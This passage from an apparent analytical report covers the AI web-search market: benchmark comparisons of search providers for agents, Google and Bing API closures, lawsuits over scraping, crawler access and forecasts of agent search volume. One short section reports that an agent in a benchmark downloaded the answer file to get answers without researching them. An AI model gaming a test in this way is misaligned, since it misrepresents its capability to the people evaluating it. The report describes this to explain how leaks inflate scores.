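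The three providers also helped with different questions. The agent answered only ten questions correctly whichever provider it used, but 44 with at least one of them. Using the best provider for each question would therefore give 44 correct answers instead of 26. Nobody knows in advance which provider that is, but the gap helps explain why some companies pay for several. It also suggests that search isn't a commodity even when providers score equally, because a customer who switches may lose some answers and gain others.

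This study gives some support to the idea that owning an index produces better evidence, since Brave certainly has one and the other two may not. But it includes neither Exa nor Parallel. It also has no run without search, so it can't show how many questions the model could have answered without searching. With Firecrawl, the agent answered 26 questions correctly, but the judge found evidence for only 19.

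### Why a strong agent can hide differences

An agent can make up for a poor search by trying again. Suppose one engine finds the right page in 50% of searches and another in 30%. If every new query has the same chance of success, the better engine finds the page within ten searches 99.9% of the time and the worse one 97.2%. Those success rates are almost equal, but the agent needs 3.3 searches on average with the worse engine and only two with the better one.

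That difference affects the cost. In Artificial Analysis's comparison, the model ran 11.2 searches per task with Exa's fast search and 9.4 with its standard search. It also used about 30% more tokens with the fast search, and the total cost was higher. With Parallel's basic search, the model used twice as many tokens as with the advanced one, though its score was only two points lower. But no number of searches will find a page that isn't in the index, and this is where owning a larger index should help most.

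The choice of model matters too. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) reports tests in which the agent could read only the excerpts each provider returned, not full pages. OpenRouter offers all these providers to its users, so it has little reason to favour one. The table shows the share of correct answers when the agent had up to 25 turns.

| Model | Perplexity | Parallel | Exa | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
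| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 82.2% | 6.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 77.9% | 77.8% | 4.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.0% | 56.0% | 68.4% | 18.0 points |

The providers' scores differ much more with Luna than with Sol, a stronger model from the same company. Sol can probably work out an answer from partial clues or write a better query when the results are poor. But the 18-point gap is uncertain because the scores come from very different numbers of questions, such as 100 for Perplexity with Luna and 1,241 for Exa with Sol.

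More searches alone didn't close the gaps. With Sol, the gap between Perplexity, Parallel and Exa grew from three points with one turn to almost five with 25. With Luna, it grew from 10 points to 18. BrowseComp questions require several discoveries in a row, so missing a page early on can send the agent in the wrong direction. *SAGE* (2026), a test of how research agents find scientific papers, similarly found that the number of searches isn't the main driver of accuracy. A weak search engine seems to matter less when the agent searches well.

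Perplexity did best with all four models. OpenRouter (2026) found that it also did best on WideSearch, where agents using Sol had to fill in whole tables. But Perplexity scored 15 points lower than Exa on NEEDLE. Perplexity may return more useful text even when its list of pages is worse, or Keenable's queries may suit Exa better. In either case, a customer can't tell from one ranking which search engine is best.

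Some agents can get a benchmark's answers from leaks instead of researching them. Gusev and colleagues show one agent that downloaded the WideSearch answer file and another that named the right album before running any search, presumably because the answer was in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) studies how such leaks inflate public benchmark scores. The leaks may also favour a large index, which is more likely to contain the answers.

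### What a fair test needs

Artificial Analysis's method is a good start. It keeps the model, tools and questions the same, includes a run without search, and removes known leaks from both search results and opened pages. Part of its question set is private, and it reports cost and time as well as accuracy. But it uses only one model. A better version would add a much stronger one, give a margin of error for each score, and alternate between providers during the test so that a change on the web affects them all.

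A good score doesn't show whether owning an index is the reason, because each provider also ranks pages and extracts text in its own way. To test the index itself, a researcher could take the pages that Exa and Google return for the same queries, apply the same ranking and extraction to both sets, and give the same amount of text from each to the same agent. If Exa still did better, its index would be the likely reason. A simpler test that Exa ran in November 2025 is also somewhat useful, because Exa passed ten results to a small model that couldn't search again and so had less chance to compensate for poor results.

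Customers also need things that accuracy tests don't measure. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (April 2026) describes an agent that predicts events and practises on past ones. The agent mustn't see anything published after the date of its forecast, or it could look up the outcome. It therefore searches with Brave, whose date filter proved quite reliable, though the dates still needed a second check. The researchers had briefly tried Perplexity, AskNews, Exa, Serper and Tavily, and each had at least one of three faults: an unreliable or missing date filter, excerpts without the full text, or a high price. They don't say which faults Exa had.

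Google's results are still good enough for some demanding work. *LifeSearch* (2026), an October comparison of 12 leading research agents, gave all of them Google's results through Serper and used Jina Reader to open pages. This shows that researchers could test the strongest models without a search engine designed for agents, though it doesn't prove that Google's results are the best.

Owning an index may help most when a customer wants very long lists of results. In *Ex-employee at Exa on building search infrastructure for AI data pipelines*, Asplund interviewed a former Exa engineer who now uses Exa to collect large numbers of results every day, about 80% of them relevant. The engineer values being able to get thousands of results from one query, but otherwise sees little difference between providers. Tests like BrowseComp, whose questions each have one short answer, can't measure this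 advantage. A useful test would measure how many of the companies or articles that fit a description each provider finds and misses.

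## Whether search providers can keep reaching the web

No other search company can cut off a provider that owns its index, an advantage that accuracy tests don't measure. Microsoft closed its main search API to outside developers in 2025, Google will close its own on 1 January 2027, and Google and Brave have both made their result pages harder to copy. Exa avoids these problems because it has its own index, but it still needs websites to admit its crawler, and many have become less willing to do so.

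### Microsoft and Google close their search APIs

Microsoft shut down Bing's public API in August 2025, about three months after announcing the closure. The replacement was tied to Microsoft's own tools and was of little use to a wrapper that wanted to resell raw results. Web IQ didn't open to all of Microsoft's cloud customers until fifteen months later. Brave (2026) argued that the Bing closure and Google's lawsuit against SerpApi had left its API as "the only viable option for AI app makers". That claim ignores Exa and Parallel, but companies that had built their products on Bing did have to find a new supplier within months.

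On 20 January 2026 Google announced that existing customers of its Custom Search JSON API would have to leave by 1 January 2027, and it no longer accepts new ones. The API dates from around 2010 and returns the titles, links and short descriptions of search results as data. Customers get 100 free queries a day and then pay $5 per 1,000, up to a limit of 10,000 a day, according to Schmalbach (2026) in *Google's Custom Search API Has an Expiration Date*.

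Heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that Google suggests two replacements. One, Vertex AI Search, covers up to 50 websites. The other covers the whole web, but Google publishes no prices for it, and customers have to fill in a form and wait for a quote.

This closure matters less to large providers than it may seem, because Google's daily limit already ruled out building a big business on the API. Exa is preparing for at least 100,000 searches per second, a rate that would use up the daily allowance in a tenth of a second.

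The developers who lose out are mostly small, but providers are trying to attract them with guides such as Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API* (2026) and Parallel's *Google Custom Search API alternatives for AI agents* (2026). A customer who used Google's full allowance every day would bring Exa only about $25,000 a year at list prices, so Exa would need a great many of them to make much difference to its $2.2 billion valuation.

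### How services copy result pages

Many wrappers never had a contract with the search engine whose results they sell. One API directory lists 31 companies that turn search result pages into data, according to *SERP APIs are built for agents and govern their own contracts least* (2026), though some are general scraping businesses.

SerpApi, the best-known company selling scraped Google results, sends queries to Google from many different internet addresses and makes each one look as if it came from an ordinary person's browser. Google's anti-bot system, SearchGuard, responds to suspicious requests with a test, such as a picture puzzle or a small program that the browser has to run. Google alleges that SerpApi solves the test once and shares the resulting pass with machines around the world.

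Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that Google alleges hundreds of millions of fake queries a day, which would be roughly 1.5% to 6.5% of all Google searches. SerpApi has only about 42 staff and a few million dollars in revenue. It charges about $9 to $25 per 1,000 searches, compared with $5 for Google's own API, and customers pay the difference because Google won't sell them the volume they need. SerpApi also charges more than Exa, whose price is $7, even though SerpApi's results don't include the text of the pages. Some of these customers only want to track their ranking on Google, but the price still suggests that Google's results remain valuable for use in software.

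### How the engines are fighting back

In August 2026, Google began hiding the addresses of its search results. It now often replaces them with coded references, which it converts into the real addresses only when someone follows the links. Autom's *google.com/goto* (2026) reports that this was happening consistently for people who weren't logged in. Unless a scraper can decode the references itself, it has to make up to ten extra requests to get ten addresses, and Google can refuse any of them. Autom, which sells scraped Google results, announced the change together with an update to its own service, so Google hasn't stopped scraping, though it has probably made it slower and more expensive.

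Brave copied the idea in November, replacing the direct links in its search results with encrypted ones to prevent bulk scraping, according to *Brave Search to encrypt result links after Google’s scraping crackdown* (Lekander, 2026). Brave has a good commercial reason to do this, since scrapers that give up may become customers for its API.

A small co-operative that runs an AI chat service for its members had been using software to collect free results from several search engines. *Web search: upstream engines are blocking or cloaking results* (2026), a support ticket from 24 November, records that only Yahoo still gave usable results. Links from Brave no longer worked, Google and Mojeek refused the requests, DuckDuckGo and Startpage required proof that a person was searching, and Bing returned irrelevant pages.

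The co-operative's 53 members had made 4,449 searches in the previous 30 days. The ticket recommends Brave's paid API, at about $17 a month after a free allowance. It compares alternatives including Tavily, You.com and Mojeek, but not Exa. So blocking scrapers creates demand for paid search, but Exa has to compete for it with other providers, including the search engines that block them.

### The lawsuits over copied results

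Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work. Google didn't sue for ordinary copyright infringement, presumably because links and facts aren't protected by copyright and the descriptions in its search results come from other people's pages. Damages under this section start at $200 per violation, and SerpApi calculated that it would owe at least $7.06 trillion based on Google's count of violations.

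Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in northern California has dismissed the case twice. On 20 July 2026, she permanently rejected the claim over ordinary search results, because the lock has to protect a copyrighted work. She let Google try again over material it licenses from others, such as the photographs in the information boxes beside its results, but Google had to show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* explains that permission to display a photograph doesn't by itself include permission to lock it up.

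Google filed a new complaint in August, citing its licence with Reddit, two unnamed partners and its own privacy policy. On 9 November the judge found all four insufficient and gave Google until 30 November to amend the complaint again. The case would end permanently if Google missed that deadline, according to *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026).

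The judge rejected several of SerpApi's arguments and has not ruled that its scraping is lawful. She accepted that using disguised browsers and shared passes could count as bypassing a technical barrier, and that a company can sue without owning the copyright. So a plaintiff with clearer rights to the content might succeed where Google failed.

Reddit may be that plaintiff. It sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other companies in New York in October 2025 over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results. By August 2026 the court had allowed most of Reddit's claims under the same law to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi argued that SearchGuard can't be a lock if anyone with a browser can read the page. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to let in residents but not other visitors. It also found that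 at least some of the excerpts could be creative enough for copyright protection.

The two courts differ on whether the agreement between Reddit and Google authorised SearchGuard. The New York court found this plausible because Reddit had described specific restrictions on use and a duty to protect its content. The California judge later decided that Google's account of the licence didn't show this. The courts were considering different complaints, and both rulings concern only whether the allegations are strong enough to proceed, so neither settles whether SerpApi broke the law.

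The New York ruling is worse for wrappers, because it could make them liable even when they buy the scraped results from someone else. Reddit alleges that Perplexity ran the queries itself using SerpApi's tool, and the court accepted that this could make Perplexity directly responsible. A wrapper in the same position could remove Reddit's pages from its results, but other websites could bring similar claims.

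### What Google must share with its rivals

An antitrust ruling may give competitors a legal way to get Google's results. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he declined to break up the company but ordered it to give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of certain information from its index, along with some data about what users search for and click on. Google also has to sell them search results for five years while they develop their own engines.

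To qualify, a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete with Google in search. Mehta treated makers of AI chatbots as possible competitors, but Exa's position is less clear because it sells search for software to use and has no search engine for the public. A company that only wants to resell Google's results would probably find it harder to qualify than one building an index.

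The information from the index is mainly about pages, such as their addresses, and doesn't include copies of them, so a competitor would still have to crawl the pages. The information would also start to go out of date as soon as Google handed it over. The right to buy results could be more useful because those results would reflect Google's latest crawling and ranking.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing while the appeal continued. Exa's investors therefore couldn't know in May whether the remedy would survive. In November, Google still offered its API for searching the whole web only to partners with an agreement.

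### How websites admit or refuse crawlers

Exa doesn't need Google's permission to build an index, but it does need access to millions of websites. The traditional way for a site to give instructions to crawlers is robots.txt, a small text file at a standard address. It might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
```

A site's operator can use its robots.txt file to ask a crawler called ExampleBot to stay out of the site's archive. The file cannot block the crawler, and the request works only if the crawler has a name and its owner chooses to obey.

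Brave's crawler doesn't identify itself by a distinct name, so a publisher can't use robots.txt to exclude Brave alone. Brave says it won't crawl a page that Google's crawler may not visit. A publisher can also mark a page with an instruction not to index it, but the usual form of that instruction removes the page from Google too. Brave's justification is that many sites would admit Google and block everyone else. This has some merit, because a new search engine can't send sites enough visitors to make admitting it worthwhile. But publishers then have to risk their Google traffic to keep their work out of Brave's API.

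Sites that don't trust the name a crawler gives can check where its requests come from. Google publishes the internet addresses its crawler uses, so a site can recognise an impostor. In a newer method, the crawler signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key. Verification is also becoming a commercial requirement, since Cloudflare accepts only providers with verified crawlers for its Web Search API.

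A crawler that can't prove its identity may be blocked because of how other bots behave. In *Combating AI Bots*, a post on Brave's forum, a website host describes enormous numbers of bots that pretend to be ordinary browsers and ignore crawl-rate limits, some of which knock smaller sites offline. The host now makes visitors from data centres pass a test but lets the big search engines through. Brave's crawler gets the test page, so Brave's search results show that page instead of the site's content. Exa could identify its crawler and still face this problem on any site whose owner has never heard of Exa.

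### Blocking by default and payment per crawl

Cloudflare made it much easier for sites to refuse AI crawlers in July 2025, when it began blocking them by default on sites new to its network. *Making AI search smarter*, a post by Conroy on Cloudflare's blog, explains the reasoning. For nearly 30 years, sites let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors, whom they could show advertisements or sell subscriptions. An agent reads the passage it needs and usually sends nobody to the page. From a publisher's point of view, Exa therefore offers less than an ordinary search engine in return for the same copying.

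Cloudflare also began testing a system called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the site responds with a price and the code 402, which means "Payment Required". If the crawler's owner is willing to pay, the crawler repeats the request and accepts the price. Cloudflare then delivers the page, charges the owner and passes the money to the publisher.

The cost to a search provider would depend heavily on how often it revisits pages. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the owners of 1% of the 100 billion pages Exa serves charged a tenth of a cent per visit. Crawling those billion pages once would cost $1 million. Crawling them every month would cost $12 million a year, which Exa could afford, but crawling them every day would cost $365 million a year, slightly more than Exa had raised in total by May 2026. Exa would have to choose which pages to keep fresh, probably including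 the news and prices that agents most need to look up.

Some content costs far more, such as Reddit's posts, which Google reportedly licensed for about $60 million a year. Exa's entire latest funding round would cover only about four years of access at that price. Google can spread the cost across billions of searches a day, and it also uses the posts in its other AI products.

Parallel's Index pays publishers according to how much their work contributes to an agent's task. This is safer for Parallel than paying for each crawl, because it owes nothing for pages that agents never use, but publishers have to trust Parallel's measurements and may get very little. Exa doesn't seem to have a comparable scheme. If it has to introduce one, it will lose some of the usual advantage of an index, which is that additional searches cost little once the index is built.

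### The newspapers' suits against Brave

The most serious legal threat to companies with their own index came on 2 November 2026, when the New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. The publishers of the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News brought a similar suit the same day. Both suits accuse Brave of copying the papers' articles into its index and selling them to AI companies through its API. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers, though none of the five is a defendant.

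The newspapers also object to parts of Brave's business that Exa doesn't share, including a browser setting for getting around paywalls and a crawler they say they can't identify or block. But they mainly object to Brave copying pages into an index and charging software for access to it, which is also how Exa and Parallel make money. Brave argues that it does what every search engine does, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

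Brave's defence is strongest for a search engine that shows a sentence or two and a link, because readers still have a reason to visit the article. It is weaker for a service that returns long passages. Exa typically sends 2,000 to 4,000 characters per result through OpenRouter, while an 800-word news article has about 5,000, so an agent could get most of the article without needing the original. Developers value Exa for supplying the useful text directly, so making its passages much shorter would make it less attractive. Exa has been trying to extract only the relevant facts, which might reduce the legal risk as well as token costs.

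The possible damages are large enough to destroy a start-up. Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) reports that the three newspapers in the second suit together have more than 32,500 registered issues. American copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for deliberate infringement. If a court treated each issue as one work and found that Brave had infringed them all, the total would be between about $24 million and $4.9 billion. That is an extreme case, since Brave may not have copied every issue, and a settlement is more likely. The newspapers put Brave's revenue last year at more than $100 million. Many other publishers could bring the same claims.

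A loss for Brave would also affect companies that use its results. Anthropic might have to find another supplier, and Exa could gain a very large customer if its own position looked safer. Exa might benefit if the court objected mainly to Brave's anonymous crawler and paywall tool, but it would need licences too if the court objected to selling passages from newspaper articles at all.

### Who gains from each change

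| Change | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Google close their older APIs | Exa, Parallel, Brave | Small developers and wrappers |
| Search engines hide their result links | Providers with an index to sell | SerpApi and customers of similar services |
| Google has to sell results to competitors | Newer search companies that qualify | Exa and Brave, whose indexes become less scarce |
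| Websites block unfamiliar crawlers | Google and Microsoft | Keenable, Seltz and, to a lesser extent, Exa |
| Publishers can demand payment | Publishers and the richest search companies | Providers that need fresh pages but have little money |

Closed APIs and hidden links support the investors' case for Exa because they remove cheap substitutes. They are also part of why Bryk is confident that wrappers can't compete. Customers will care more about who owns an index if services without their own may soon stop working.

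Website restrictions on crawling raise Exa's costs but also make it harder for new competitors to start. Exa began crawling years before Keenable, so it has had more time to collect pages and learn which sites are worth revisiting. But its old copies lose value as pages change, so this head start lasts only if sites keep letting Exa crawl them. Google and Microsoft have a much more durable advantage because most sites still want the visitors they send.

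If Google has to sell its results to competitors, a new company could offer good search from its first day and build its own index gradually. That would undermine the argument that few companies can build a whole search system, at least for companies that qualify to buy the results. Exa might qualify and use Google's results to fill gaps in its own, but so could its rivals. Exa would be worst off if the courts both upheld the order against Google and made search providers license the articles they sell, because it would then face more competitors and higher costs.

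## Whether agents will search as much as the forecasts say

Exa could absorb higher crawling and licensing costs more easily if agents searched as much as it expects. In May 2026 Bryk forecast that AI agents would search the web more than people that year, and that within a few years language models would run 1,000 times as many searches as Google did at the time. Agents clearly search far more than they did a year ago. But published data don't show that they overtook people in 2026, and reaching 1,000 times Google's volume would require much more growth than anyone has yet measured.

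### What counts as a search

The simplest unit for counting agent searches is one query sent to a web search engine. If a person asks an agent to compare three insurance policies and the agent sends 12 queries, that counts as 12 searches. Opening a page or looking through a company's own files doesn't count.

Exa counts requests, which include more than searches. Releasebot's *Exa Release Notes* (2026), a repost of the company's announcements, explains that an agent following a delayed flight can fetch the same page from Exa repeatedly. Each fetch is a request, though it isn't a search. Exa's total also includes questions that Ecosia passes on from its human users.

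Google's count is unclear too. Gadget Hacks points out that Google doesn't say whether follow-up questions in AI Mode, its conversational search, count as separate queries. The total may also include some of the queries that SerpApi and similar services send while posing as people.

Bryk worded the longer forecast in two ways on the same day. The company's announcement compares future searches with Google's volume "today", which is a fixed target. His essay for Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter compares them with searches by humans, a number that is probably still rising. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* that Google's queries were growing faster in October than at any time in five years.

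### Agents and people in 2026

Google said in 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. Bryk said Exa was handling about 2 billion requests a month by October 2026, according to Faisal's *Exa in Talks to Raise Series D* (2026). That is about 24 billion a year, or about 0.5% of Google's volume.

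The table adds the other volumes that are public or can be roughly estimated. It leaves out Parallel, Tavily and Microsoft, whose volumes are not established.

| Source | Searches or requests per day | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 13.7 billion | 100% |
| ChatGPT (rough estimate) | 0.6–1.6 billion | 5–12% |
| SerpApi (as Google alleges) | 0.2–0.9 billion | 1.5–6.5% |
| Brave's API | 0.1–0.2 billion | About 1% |
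| Exa | 0.07 billion | 0.5% |

The ChatGPT row is based on about 2.5 billion prompts a day in early 2026, a figure from YesPress, a secondary source. In tests by Amani and colleagues, OpenAI's model searched on 14% of prompts, and the chatbots that searched sent 1.8 to 4.6 queries each time. Multiplying these gives 0.6 to 1.6 billion searches a day. Some searches may be counted in two rows, because OpenAI was reportedly a SerpApi customer. Many SerpApi queries also only check where a website ranks. Even with these possible overcounts, the four rows below Google add up to at most a fifth of its volume.

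The estimate depends heavily on how often chatbots search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 82.5% of the same prompts. If ChatGPT searched as often and sent 4.6 queries each time, it would run about 9.5 billion searches a day, or 70% of Google's volume. Gemini and the other assistants could then push the total past Google's. So Bryk's forecast for 2026 could be right if chatbots search on most prompts, but it's probably wrong if they search as rarely as OpenAI's model did in that test. Agrawal, who has as much reason as Bryk to talk up agent search, didn't think agents had overtaken people by July.

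### Why web traffic doesn't settle it

Bots did overtake people in 2026 by another measure. PPC Land reports that they made 57.4% of the requests for web content that Cloudflare recorded in early June, a majority that Cloudflare's chief executive had not expected for more than another year. IBM's *The web's top user?* cautions that the figure may be misleading.

Much of that traffic comes from crawlers collecting text to train models. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that training accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose the company could identify, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawling only for search made up a small and shrinking share.

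Visits by agents are growing much faster, from a low base. Fortune (2026) reports HUMAN Security's finding that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost 80-fold. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI traffic. Cloudflare found that visits triggered by a user's request to an AI product grew more than 15-fold during 2025.

These traffic figures are good evidence that people are using agents more, but they can't show how many searches those agents run. When an agent searches Exa and reads the stored passages, no website receives a visit, so the search doesn't appear in traffic data. If the agent then opens ten pages, the data can show ten visits for one search.

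### What 1,000 times Google's volume would take

Bryk's forecast of a thousand times Google's present volume works out to almost 14 trillion searches a day, or about 160 million a second. Exa plans to handle hundreds of thousands a second. At 200,000 a second, it could handle about 1.3 times Google's present volume, or roughly one eight-hundredth of Bryk's forecast. The May funding isn't paying for a thousandfold increase, though Exa doesn't expect to serve the whole market and can add machines later.

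The part of this demand that matters to Exa has four factors:

**Searches sold by independent providers = number of agents × tasks per agent × searches per task × share bought from independent providers**

#### How fast agents are spreading

Nobody publishes a reliable count of agents. The usual substitutes are the number of people using AI products, the amount of text that models process and what customers spend.

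| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of Google's Gemini app | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.5 times, to over 1 billion |
| Tokens per minute through Google's model APIs | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | About 4.5 times |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | January to August 2026 | 3.5 times |

The Google figures come from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), and the revenue figures come from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

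Use per person is evidently growing faster than the number of users. That favours Exa, because the work agents do for a billion users might grow a thousandfold even though the number of users can't. But none of these measures isolates search. An agent that spends an hour rewriting a company's code can use millions of tokens without sending a search query.

If agents now search a tenth as much as Google's users, they would reach 1,000 times Google's present volume in about six years at 4.5-fold annual growth, or in four years at tenfold growth. Exa's revenue has grown almost tenfold a year for three years, but from a tiny base. For Bryk's "few years" to be right, the whole market would have to keep up that pace.

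#### Tasks that nobody starts by hand

If the thousandfold volume came only from the Gemini app's billion users, each would need to make about 13,700 searches a day. People won't ask that many questions, so most of the searches would have to come from tasks that run on their own.

According to Exa's October announcement, reposted by Releasebot, agents usually watch for news by running a search every few hours, and most commercial agents limit users to between 3 and 15 scheduled tasks. If a billion people each had 15 tasks that searched every three hours, the tasks would produce 120 billion searches a day, almost nine times Google's volume but less than 1% of the forecast.

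Companies would have to supply most of the rest. Agrawal's lender would run at most about a million searches for each week's checks on small businesses. It would take about 96 million programmes of that size to reach the forecast.

Exa also said that most scheduled searches find nothing new, though the customer pays for each search and for the tokens used to read the results. It was promoting Monitors, a product that keeps a record of what it has already found and contacts the agent only when something changes. Exa cut the price of Monitors from $15 to $2 per 1,000 runs (*Changelog*, 2026). Cheaper monitoring may encourage people to monitor more things. But if customers replace ordinary searches with Monitors, Exa earns less from each check, so revenue won't rise as much as volume.

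#### Whether better models search more

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models the same Brave search engine and 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer. To find which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first, for example, a model has to identify the creator, find his films and compare their dates. The table gives six of the results.

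| Model | Correct answers | Average searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 4.28 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 4.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 3.98 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 67.3% | 4.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 3.17 |

The most accurate model searched less than its closest rivals, though GPT-4.1 searched least and was much less accurate. Across all 15 models, accuracy was weakly correlated with the number of searches, at about 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

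Several new models searched less than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.98 searches, down from 4.66 for Opus 4.1, while accuracy rose from 65% to 73%. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.39, down from 3.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its accuracy was 20 points higher. GPT-5, however, searched more than GPT-4.1.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded 9 to 11 searches per task when GPT-5.6 Luna used Exa. But the test questions were harder to research, so Luna may not search more than older models would on the same task. The earlier and newer results together suggest that a better model needs fewer searches for a given question, while people give it larger jobs that contain more questions. Demand for search would still rise if the number of questions per job grew faster than the number of searches per question fell.

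#### Who supplies the searches

Exa earns nothing when a model developer's built-in search tool uses the developer's own index or one from a company other than Exa. Rijo reports that Google is about to add agents that can make bookings and purchases to its search engine. Those agents may run a great many searches, but Google doesn't need to buy searches from Exa.

Bryk's forecast covers all language models, so it could come true without making Exa large. Exa's 67 million requests a day equal only 4% to 11% of the rough estimate for ChatGPT alone. If the total number of agent searches doubled but independent providers' share halved, they would sell no more searches than before.

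### What can replace a web search

A customer can reduce its search bill by caching, which means storing an answer and reusing it. Suppose 50,000 developers ask a coding tool about the same change in Prefect on the same day. The tool could search once, save the relevant documentation and use it for everyone. Caching works well for popular software, whose documentation changes only with new versions, but badly for information that soon goes out of date, such as share prices or the live flight data Exa added in November.

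Caching would reduce Exa's sales most on common questions, where good results are also easiest to find elsewhere. Rare questions are harder to cache because few other users ask them, which fits the investors' argument that Exa's value lies in rare and changing information. But because agents can reuse cached results for common questions, estimating searches from the number of agents alone would overstate how many they will buy.

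Agents also often work with private data. An assistant that answers a customer's question about an invoice needs the company's accounts, and coding agents often work from local code. A web index doesn't contain those files, so companies may pay another supplier to search them. As agents take over more office work, searches of private data could easily grow faster than searches of the web.

The model's own memory is a weaker substitute. Cheng and colleagues found that, on a separate set of questions to be answered without searching, Gemini 3 Pro was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 63.2% for its predecessor. This may be part of why Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer searches. But GPT-5.1 did worse from memory than GPT-5, so newer models don't always improve in this way.

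### Dependence on a few customers

Exa doesn't publish what share of its requests or revenue comes from each of its largest customers. The best evidence about one of them is Asplund's undated interview, *Product manager at Ecosia on building AI-powered summaries with search*. Ecosia was paying Exa about $300,000 a month for summaries that appeared about 500,000 times a day. The transcript is inconsistent about the speaker's employer and dates, so these figures are only approximate.

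If Ecosia was already paying that much in September 2025, it provided more than a third of Exa's revenue, which Sacra puts at an annualised $10 million for that month. A year later, the same payment would have been less than 4% of the total, because revenue from other customers had grown much faster.

Coding companies were probably prominent among them, since Sacra links Exa's early growth to coding tools and research agents. Serving many competing coding tools protects Exa if one fails, but not if they all start caching documentation or relying on the model developers' search.

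Exa's volume also suggests that a few customers are very large. Sacra's *Few Providers Will Dominate AI Search* describes a business that runs 5,000 Exa searches a day as a "power user". Exa would need more than 13,000 such businesses to reach 67 million requests a day, but in May it reported only a little over 5,000 companies as customers. Small developers and new customers account for some of the difference, but some companies probably send millions of requests a day.

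SpaceX bought Cursor, the first customer Bryk named in May, and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, DevOps.com reported. Since February 2026, SpaceX has also owned xAI, a model developer that competes with the companies whose models Cursor offers. xAI sells its own search tool, so SpaceX has a reason and the means to move Cursor's searches in-house.

There is no public sign that it has done so. Faisal still listed Cursor among Exa's customers in late November. xAI may also depend on outside search, since the newspapers suing Brave name xAI as one of Brave's customers. A coding tool that gives its users worse documentation could lose them to a rival, so there is good reason to keep Exa if Exa's results are better.

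Losing Cursor would hurt Exa less if its other requests were growing quickly. Suppose Cursor accounts for a tenth of Exa's requests, an invented figure. If the remaining requests were growing tenfold a year, Exa would make up the loss in less than three weeks. It would need almost two months if they were doubling each year, and about seven months if they were growing by 20% a year.

Ecosia's manager said replacing Exa wouldn't be very painful, because Ecosia had designed its software to make switching easy. Ecosia had also begun working on its own index with a French search engine. But the manager thought Exa could raise its price somewhat and praised its engineers for adapting the product. Good service may keep a customer that has alternatives, though tailoring the product to each customer takes people and time.

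### What a slowdown would do to revenue

Exa charges for searches, pages and answers instead of selling subscriptions for each employee, so its revenue follows usage almost immediately, as Sacra's *Spend Scales With Workload and Adoption* describes. When customers use the product less, Exa earns less unless they have agreed to a minimum payment, while a software company with annual subscriptions still gets paid. Exa hasn't published the terms of its large contracts.

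Exa could run into trouble even if usage keeps growing. Its requests will reach 20 billion a month by October 2027 if they keep growing tenfold a year, but only 4 billion if they double. At the same price per request, the slower growth would bring in a fifth as much revenue.

If agents search less than forecast, Exa would still have to pay for the machines it had bought in advance. It is preparing for hundreds of thousands of requests a second, but the two billion it handled in October average only about 770 a second. Exa needs some spare capacity for busy periods and can buy machines in stages, but capacity for even 100,000 requests a second would be about 130 times October's average.

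Customers have reasons to limit how much they search. A company that sells a coding tool for a fixed monthly fee makes less profit on users whose agents search more. Ecosia used Exa for only 30% to 40% of its searches and left out simple ones, such as those from people looking for Facebook. Its manager told Asplund that because Ecosia paid for each query, it had to consider cost every time it decided when to use Exa.

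So far there is little sign of a general slowdown. The tokens passing through Google's model APIs rose by about 40% in the third quarter of 2026, about as fast as in the second. But Ecosia's use of Exa stayed fairly flat after it added the summaries, because its users' searches hadn't changed much. An established product gives Exa steady income rather than rapid growth, so Exa needs a constant supply of new agents, or of new tasks for existing ones, to keep growing tenfold.

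## What revenue the valuation requires

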